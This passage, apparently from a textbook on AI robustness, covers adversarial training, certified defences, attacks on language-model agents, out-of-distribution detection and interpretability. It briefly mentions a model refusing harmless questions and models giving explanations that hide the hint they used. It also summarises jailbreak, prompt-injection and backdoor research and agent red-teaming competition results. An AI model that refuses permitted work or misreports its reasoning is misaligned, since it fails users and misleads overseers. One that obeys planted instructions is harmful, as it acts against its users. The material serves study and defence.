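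For a linear model, one step finds the best attack exactly. In a network the slopes change as the image changes, so a long step can overshoot. The iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α × sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x_t), y)))

Π stands for a correction that brings any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.

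### Training against the attack

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E_P[max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The attacker solves the inner part and the developer solves the outer part. The algorithm attacks a batch of training images using the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and repeats. Group DRO also minimises a worst case, but over a short list of groups rather than every permitted alteration of every image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a one-step version on their digits, which cut the error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images instead left the error above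 86%.

If the inner maximum in the formula is small, no permitted attack can do much harm. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, and an attack that gets stuck on a low peak of the loss will make the network look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment makes this conjecture reasonable but doesn't prove it. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of images correctly under attack.

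That figure has risen slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same attacks. The best of 98 CIFAR-10 models classified 75.28% of images correctly when the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and the average was 53.44%. The newest entries date from 2024.

The defence also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Where Bunzel could find a normally trained model with the same architecture, the defended one was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on the hundred-category CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Papers on defences rarely report this comparison, so it is hard for a company to judge whether the protection is worth having.

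A perfect score is probably out of reach. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small study with human testers that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels. A ceiling near 90% is therefore a better benchmark for the 75% score than 100%. The paper estimates that current methods would still need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach human performance, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

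### Certified defence

After adversarial training, researchers can say only that known attacks failed to change a particular prediction. A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a guarantee from almost any classifier, including networks too large for earlier methods.

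The procedure replaces one prediction with a vote. Developers train a base classifier on noisy images. In use, they make many copies of the input, add fresh random noise to each, classify all of them, and return the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading answer has a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, the vote cannot change for any alteration shorter than

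R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

The guarantee works because altering the image by δ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. Cohen and colleagues showed that the leading answer loses votes fastest when the base classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the alteration. In the example, an alteration of length 0.5 could cut the share from 90% to about 61%, and one of length 0.64 could cut it to half. The proof requires no assumptions about the network's internals.

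The method has considerable limits. Nobody can calculate a network's vote shares exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling. In the experiments, each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies, took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, and had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, smoothing gave correct and certified answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. The model for the larger radius classified only 44% of ordinary images correctly. A certificate also covers only the stability of an answer, so a wrong answer can be certified.

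The radius R is an ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An attacker who moves every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255, the limit on RobustBench's ImageNet track, makes a change of length 6.1, about twice the largest radius in that experiment. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, along with a line of negative results about smoothing. A certificate is useful only against attacks that its threat model covers, and cropping a boxing match is far outside any of these regions.

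### Why published defences fell

Most defences come without a proof of robustness, and their record is poor. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, for example by passing the image through a step with no usable slope or by transforming it at random. This hinders attacks that follow the gradient, but the inputs that fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each design and overcame six of the seven completely and one partially, keeping to the threat model in each original paper. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which did not rely on disrupting the gradient, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

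The original tests had mostly used attacks that predated the defence. Gilmer and colleagues describe attack and defence as a game in which the order of play matters a great deal. If the attacker has to go first, the attacks form a fixed population of inputs, and the defender can train on samples of it or learn to detect it. Real attackers usually go second and can study the defence, so a test with old attacks makes the defender's task easier than it usually is in practice.

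Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which evaluators design for a specific defence after it is final. Like cryptographers, they assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and they let the defender keep only secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as fresh random numbers. Attackers have to keep to the stated threat model to claim they have broken the defence.

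Some results should make evaluators suspicious of their own attack. Athalye and colleagues list several, such as a one-step attack beating an iterated one or a black-box attack beating a white-box one. In both cases, the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Even if every attack in a careful evaluation fails, the defence isn't proven, because a single attack that nobody tried could still break it.

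Defences for language models have also failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used such attacks to overcome 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most. The original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority of these defences.

### Attacks on language models

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes several kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who tries to get harmful content past the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes or disclose private information. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data to change the model's behaviour. This can create a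 backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections fit the broad definition of an adversarial example, since the attacker designs an input for a trained model. Poisoning corrupts the model, which may then fail on ordinary inputs. A backdoor attack requires both a corrupted model and an input that contains a trigger.

The largest public test of these attacks on AI agents at the time ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the competition, which Gray Swan AI organised with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models, without knowing which model they were facing. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a role for the agent, rules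 it had to follow and a violation for the attacker to bring about. For instance, an agent acting as a medical clerk was not allowed to reveal one patient's records to another. Automated judges ruled on each submission, and human experts heard appeals. The agents were commercial models, some of them not yet released, but their tools were simulated, so the attacks did not affect any real business.

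Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario it faced. As a share of user sessions, which may contain many attempts, the success rate was 12.7%. Attacks hidden in outside material did much better than those typed into the chat:

| Violation | Typed into the chat | Hidden in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
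| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | no figure |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The difference matters because an agent that reads email and web pages takes in a great deal of text from strangers.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some not in the competition. One attack per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Because the attacks were hand-picked, these figures reflect what a well-supplied attacker can do rather than what an average one will do.

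*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that focused on attacks in outside material. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any hint of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 13 models and 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

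The difference between these rates and the previous year's 27.1% does not show that agents became several times safer, because the new rates count single attempts instead of sessions, and concealment made success harder. On the other hand, attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which real attackers seldom can. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not as a forecast of how often attacks succeed in practice.

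The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can make attacks much less likely to work. Both competitions found only a weak connection between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. But a 0.5% success rate still leaves a model vulnerable to a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the competition, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date.

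### What takes the place of the small change

For images, the limit on δ is mainly there to keep the correct label from changing. If an attacker can alter a picture of a cat only slightly, it still shows a cat, and "dog" is still a mistake. The limit achieves this only approximately, since the human testers found that a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels. It hardly works for text, because adding the word "not" is a small change that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

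A jailbreak doesn't need such a limit. Rando and colleagues observe that certain outputs are unacceptable whatever the input was, so there is no original answer to preserve. Never giving a certain kind of answer is in one way a simpler task than labelling every altered picture correctly, but the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the outputs, and some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect safety score, so the evaluation has to measure usefulness as well. Some inputs produce harmful text that reveals nothing new, as when a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just supplied.

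Prompt injection allows a better substitute for limiting how much a text may differ from some original. In Dziemian and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls a fixed portion of one outside source, such as the body of an email, and in most scenarios a program checks whether the agent took a specified action. The model therefore restricts where the attacker can write and what has to happen. This seems a sound replacement, at least for defining success. Gilmer and colleagues had in effect anticipated it in 2018, when they graded attackers by freedom of action, from changes that nobody can distinguish from the original, through inputs that only have to keep some content or avoid suspicion, to no constraint at all.

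The substitute cannot provide a distance, so there is no radius to certify and no obvious way to search all the permitted inputs for the worst one. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. They note that researchers could invent artificial limits, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but have mostly preferred to study realistic attackers. Problems with artificial limits would probably still be worth studying, because the pixel limit was also unrealistic and it let researchers discover that most of their defences didn't work.

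### Research or quality control

Much of the work on language models is red-teaming. When a company's testers find an input that defeats a model due for release and the developers fix the flaw, that looks like quality control. It may prevent harm without anyone outside the company learning anything new.

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for publishing attacks, exposing a real security problem and advancing scientific understanding, and ask authors to say which they have in mind. Carlini and colleagues add a reason that applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a deliberate search for the worst case might find it quickly. Attacks used this way test for accidents, which is one reason safety and security are hard to separate here.

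An attack can reasonably count as research if people learn something from it about systems other than the one attacked. By that test, the two competitions were both research and quality control. The organisers of the second gave each company the attacks on its own models, which is quality control. They also found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, and Zou and colleagues found that attacks which beat the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones too. Those findings are research, because they suggest that models share flaws and that fixing one model at a time will not remove them. Outsiders may find it hard to check such findings later, though, since companies often update their models without announcing it.

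## Out-of-distribution detection

No training method prepares a model for every input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to flag inputs a model can't handle. A self-driving car could then hand control to its driver, and a program that reads X-rays could pass the image to a radiologist.

### A score and a threshold

A detector gives each input x a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the rule is

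s(x) > τ: let the model answer

s(x) ≤ τ: flag the input

Developers rarely have examples of the strange inputs that will turn up later, so they usually set τ using ordinary data, for instance at a level that 95% of ordinary test inputs score above. The detector then raises a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary inputs. The share of strange inputs it catches depends on how well the score separates them from ordinary ones.

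It is not always obvious which inputs should count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates covariate shift, which leaves the correct labels unchanged, from semantic shift, where inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained to recognise. A food classifier should still recognise noodles in a dark photograph, but none of its labels fits a selfie. Most OOD research deals with semantic shift. The paper also offers a broader definition, under which the task is to find inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under this definition, a hospital could decide that its model should refuse all images from an unfamiliar scanner, while another hospital might expect the same model to handle them.

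### Neighbouring problems

Several research communities work on similar problems under other names. The survey by Yang and colleagues distinguishes them roughly as follows:

| Problem | What counts as normal | What the system looks for | Does it also classify normal inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | One concept, such as an undamaged part | Any departure from it, in kind or appearance | No |
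| Novelty detection | One or more known classes | New kinds of thing, often to learn from them | No |
| Open-set recognition | Several known classes | Inputs from no known class | Yes |
| OOD detection | Usually several known classes | Mostly inputs from no known class | Usually |
| Outlier detection | The majority of a data set already in hand | Members that differ markedly from the rest | No |

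Open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same problem, and differ mostly in how researchers study them. Open-set researchers usually divide one data set, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing whether the model rejects the other four. OOD researchers usually take the unfamiliar inputs from a different data set, such as pictures of house numbers for a model trained on animals and vehicles. Using a different data set makes it harder to tell whether a detector is responding to the new classes or only to a new style of picture.

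Misclassification detection is a separate task from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as predicting whether a model will get a particular test input wrong. A digit classifier that labels a sloppy 4 as a 9 has misclassified an in-distribution input. A letter Q is OOD for the same classifier, so any digit it assigns will be wrong.

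### False alarms and base rates

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray study. Here it means the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a working system must use a single threshold.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) measures a detector's performance at a single threshold, but papers define it in two ways. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then reports the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets it so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, then reports the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. Lower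 is better in both cases, but a figure of 30% means many false alarms under the first definition and many missed OOD inputs under the second.

Neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 depends on how rare OOD inputs are, so a detector can score well on both and still raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 90% of them with false alarms on 5% of the rest. It raises 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.8% of its alarms are real. A radiologist who checked every alarm would look at more than 55 ordinary images for each OOD one, and would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

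Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with one OOD input for every five ordinary ones. At that ratio, about 78% of the same detector's alarms would be real. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the ratio, because precision is the share of alarms that are real. One detector with an AUROC of 89.3% had an AUPR of 59.2%. But the AUPR depends on the ratio in the test, which may be far from the ratio in a hospital.

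### Confidence and energy

The simplest scores come from the classifier's own output. Its last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline score. Its raw value is a poor measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits, so ranking inputs by this probability still gave an AUROC of 90%. The score did worse when the strange inputs resembled the ordinary ones. For a model trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer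 to a newspaper's.

Part of the weakness comes from the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a three-class model produces the logits (5, 1, 1) for one input and (1, −3, −3) for another. Each logit in the second set is 4 lower than in the first, which divides the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor. Both inputs therefore get a top probability of about 0.965, and no threshold on that probability can separate them.

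Liu and colleagues proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits. They define the energy of an input, leaving out an optional scaling factor, as

E(x) = −log[exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

and use −E(x) as the score. For the two inputs above it is about 5.04 and 1.04, so any threshold between those values separates them. A real pair in their experiments behaved similarly. A photograph from the training classes and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

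Across six sets of OOD images, the energy score cut the share wrongly accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%, with 95% of ordinary images accepted. The average AUROC rose by only about one point, and on a set of textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute the score's success to training, where each step raises the logit of the right class and lowers the others. Since the largest logit dominates the sum, familiar inputs tend to get high scores. This makes the result plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The training loss also depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't force an unfamiliar input to have a low score.

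A good detection score need not be calibrated. A calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish one input from another. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, penalises both poor calibration and this failure to distinguish inputs. An energy score of −11.19 isn't a probability, but energy scores may still rank inputs well. Yang and colleagues point to ODIN, an early method that divides the logits by a large number before applying the softmax. This widens the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the scores may no longer be meaningful as confidence levels. Calibration methods use a much smaller divisor and aim to get the probabilities right only on ordinary data.

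### Distance from the training data

Another family of methods looks one layer earlier. Before a network produces logits it represents the input as a long list of numbers, its features, and inputs of the same class tend to form a cluster there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster:

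s(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together. The expression after the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from the class average relative to their variation in the training data. If two features are uncorrelated, a shift of 2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 4 adds (2/4)² = 0.25 to the squared distance, while a shift of 1 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds (1/0.5)² = 4.

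Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested whether it could detect images of house numbers as out-of-distribution. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32.5% of the house numbers and the plain distance score detected 54.5%. Changing each input slightly to raise its score, and combining distances from several layers of the network, increased detection to 96.4%. They chose the layer weights using validation samples, so the 96.4% result depends partly on that tuning.

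Later comparisons make these methods look less dependable. Claros Olivares (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that a network's learned features largely determine how well detection works. *CORE* (2026) reports that feature-based methods varied more in performance between older image networks and newer transformer networks than any other kind of method. A developer who changes the network may therefore have to reconsider which detector to use.

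### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, gives the model strange inputs during training. The developers collect a large, varied set of outliers and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees one. The objective is

E_P[L(f_θ(x), y)] + λ × E_O[H(U, f_θ(x′))]

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, x′ comes from the outlier set O, and H grows as the model's probabilities move away from the uniform distribution U. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

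The researchers tested the classifiers on different outliers from those used in training. With 95% of out-of-distribution inputs caught, training on outliers cut the false alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 66.3% to 14.0% for a classifier of 200 kinds of object. A classifier of house numbers trained with only natural photographs as outliers learned to detect emojis. Training on artificial noise didn't help, because the classifier memorised the noise's statistical pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

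Yang and colleagues note that performance can depend heavily on how closely the training outliers resemble the ones that turn up later. Outlier exposure may also make a model less robust. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that it made a CIFAR-10 model over 10% less accurate on images that had changed in appearance but not in class. A model trained to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images will sometimes give them on images it could have classified.

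### What theory rules out

Benchmarks cannot show how a detector would perform on inputs that nobody thought to include. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a general guarantee of performance is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ordinary examples, has an expected error that approaches the lowest achievable error as its training set grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions under consideration.

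If the pairs of ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) distributions can be anything at all, no algorithm succeeds, because the two distributions may overlap and the same input could come from either. In the extreme case, they are identical. The best rule is then to accept everything if nearly all inputs in use are ordinary, and to reject everything if nearly all are OOD. The training data contain no information about this mix, so they can't determine which rule is right.

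Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when in-distribution and OOD inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of examples fits many different boundaries, and the OOD inputs may begin just beyond any one of them. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition because their pixels can be set in only finitely many ways, but the number of possible images is far too large for this to help in practice. The theoretical results are more favorable when OOD images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion with AUC as the measure of success.

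Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of success by letting the number of examples an algorithm needs depend on the ordinary distribution, instead of requiring one number that suffices for all of them. Even under this definition, it is not enough that ordinary and OOD inputs don't overlap, but a guaranteed gap between them is sufficient. If every OOD input lies more than a distance d from every possible ordinary input, a detector can accept anything within d of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as more examples fill in the ordinary region. If that region also has a known maximum size, one number of examples is enough for every such distribution.

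This is close to what distance methods do in practice, and it may explain why they do well on benchmarks with very different kinds of images. But the guarantee requires knowing d, and the number of examples needed to fill a region grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. The guarantee also doesn't help with detecting a rare disease that looks much like a common one.

### Whether detectors ask the right question

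Li and colleagues object more directly that scores based on logits or features do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Logit scores measure the model's uncertainty about which of its labels to give, and feature scores measure whether the network's representation is unusual. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks does not need to learn what makes a dog different from both.

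Researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Detectors can also mistake in-distribution images for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a model is reasonably unsure which one to name. Logit scores distinguished these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

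To find out how much a better formula could help, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images during training. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the harder OOD sets from the ordinary images. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it somewhat. Where the features contained the necessary information, keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of OOD images made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them beforehand.

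Li and colleagues tested the main possible fixes for OOD detection. Larger models learn richer features, but the largest they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on a hard test. Adding an "anything else" class works if the examples in it resemble the OOD inputs the network meets later. A network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

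Li and colleagues' case against ensembles is weaker. An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data, and developers can treat disagreement among them as a warning. Li and colleagues argue that with enough data the models will all agree, even on strange inputs. Their experiment supports this for a single linear layer, whose weights can be determined with enough data. Whole networks are much more flexible, and may still disagree about inputs that are unlike any of the data.

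The remaining alternative is to model the ordinary data directly and flag improbable inputs. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how this can fail. Ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data rates −3 as less probable than 2 because it is further from 0. But −3 is almost certainly ordinary, since it is only about 0.0003 times as likely under the OOD curve as under the ordinary one, while 2 is about 7.4 times as likely.

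This shows that being unusual is different from coming from a particular other source. The paper recommends estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that probability depends on what the other distribution is. If nobody knows, flagging −3 is sensible. Li and colleagues are right that current scores are proxies, but a proxy may be the only option without some assumption about which other inputs will appear.

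Later work has mostly continued to improve the proxies. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores inputs by the gap between the largest logit and the others. In one comparison, this lowered the FPR95 by 2.26% relative to the maximum softmax probability, a modest gain over a baseline from 2016. *CORE* notes that methods using only logits can't detect OOD inputs with confident logits, and adds information from the part of the features that the classifier ignores. This addresses the objection to logits, but it can't help where dogs and cats have the same features.

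Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want a model to handle a change or to report it. This seems sound whichever way the argument goes. If a model is trained to give the same answer whatever scanner took the X-ray, its answers are unlikely to reveal that the scanner is new.

### General-purpose models

Most of these methods assume a list of classes and a known set of training data. A large language model writes open-ended text, so there is no list of classes for an input to fall outside. Developers also train it on web text and then on examples of how to respond, and outsiders can seldom inspect either dataset. A prompt may be common in one of these training distributions and absent from another.

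Novelty is also a poor guide to danger here. Almost any long prompt is a sequence of words that nobody has written before, and models handle most of them well, but a request for harmful instructions may closely resemble text from the web. Even in Li and colleagues' image tests, the "OOD" pictures were outside the list of labels, but a model pretrained on internet-scale data may have seen many of them. Yang and colleagues' broader definition carries over better, since developers can still specify what a model cannot or should not do. But they then have to detect inputs that call for those things, and an input's novelty is at most a clue that it does.

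A detector can compare inputs with a chosen reference set instead of the training distribution. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a language model's internal representations and flags prompts that lie far from a set of legitimate ones. This worked on several types of jailbreak. The legitimate set includes openly harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so the detector is meant to detect attempts to disguise a harmful request, while the model itself has to refuse undisguised ones.

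A model can abstain without determining whether an input is out of distribution. It declines to answer, or passes the question to a person, whenever its answer is too likely to be wrong. If a wrong diagnosis costs 100 and a radiologist's time costs 5, the model should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 5%. This idea is older than OOD detection, and it relies on calibration because the model must estimate its chance of error accurately. That estimate may fail on the inputs that matter most. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a model's predictions can vary very little on an OOD input, which then goes unnoticed. Abstaining too often is also a problem, as Claude Opus 5.5's refusals of harmless questions showed.

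Input and output classifiers are separate models that check prompts before a language model receives them, or replies before a user does. They look for harmful content, whether or not it is unusual, so they can catch a familiar kind of harmful request that an OOD detector would pass. But classifiers have training distributions too, and a prompt in an unusual language or code may be out of distribution for both the classifier and the model it protects. The base-rate problem also applies to classifiers, because most chatbot users want nothing harmful.

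For agents, a check on actions can sometimes be more exact. Könighofer and colleagues describe "shields", programs that block or replace any action that would break a formally stated safety rule. In one study, researchers wrote 43 such rules for 31 Atari games. Shielding doesn't require detecting whether a situation is new, but it does require a model of how actions lead to harm, which is far easier to write for a video game than for an agent that sends email.

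Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual reasons behind an output, even when the output looks normal. For example, an X-ray network might usually report pneumonia because of shadows on the lungs, but in one case because of a mark in the corner of the image. The answer and confidence could be the same as usual, but the internal computation would differ, so the detector should flag that case. *Slightly Aspirational AGI Safety research landscape*, a list of subfields, puts ordinary anomaly detection under robustness but calls the mechanistic kind "importantly different". It credits most of the work on the mechanistic kind to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and some to Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

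The approach would be most useful against backdoors and against models that behave well for the wrong reasons, because the input and the answer can both look normal. But it still compares each case with a reference set. If the network had relied on the mark in the corner throughout its training, that would be its normal mechanism, and the detector would not flag it. Someone would have to find out what the network's usual reasons are and judge whether they are good.

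## Explainability and interpretability

Explainability and interpretability researchers try to find out why a network produces the outputs it does. Explainability accounts for particular outputs. Authors use "interpretability" more loosely, some as a synonym for explainability and others only for models a person could follow unaided, such as a scoring sheet with six entries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use the word for understanding how a system turns inputs into outputs by observing its intermediate computations. They contrast older explainable AI, which might show which parts of an input affected the output most, with mechanistic interpretability, which aims to give a causal account of the system's internal computation.

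"Transparency" is used even more loosely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used it to mean roughly what others call interpretability. In policy, it often means that a company discloses its training data or test results, which the company can do in full even if nobody understands the model.

An explanation can persuade people without being faithful to the model's computation. Casper and Mindermann describe language models whose explanations gave a logical argument for an answer when the models had used a hint they should have ignored, such as the right option always being "B". The argument may be sound, but it doesn't let readers predict that the answer might change without the pattern of Bs, as a faithful explanation would. For safety work, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because people stop looking for the real one.

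### Shapley values

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One well-known method uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether to approve a loan from two features, income and postcode. For one applicant it gives these results:

| What the model has to go on | Chance of approval |
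|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60% |
| Income only | 50% |
| Postcode only | 40% |
| Both | 10% |

If income comes first, it lowers the chance by 10 points, and postcode then lowers it by another 40. If postcode comes first, it takes off 20 points and income takes off 30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so income gets −(10 + 30)/2 = −20 points and postcode gets −(40 + 20)/2 = −30. Together they account for the whole drop from 60% to 10%. In general,

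φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features that come before feature i, and v is the model's output when it has only the features in brackets.

Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so tools such as SHAP approximate the average over those orders. A harder problem is that most models can't run with a feature missing. The software has to substitute a value, often taken from other applicants, and different ways of choosing it give different results.

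Shapley values also depend only on the model's outputs. Two models that always give the same answers get the same values, even if they compute those answers differently. So one can't tell from the −30 for postcode whether the model uses postcode as a proxy for house prices or for ethnicity.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

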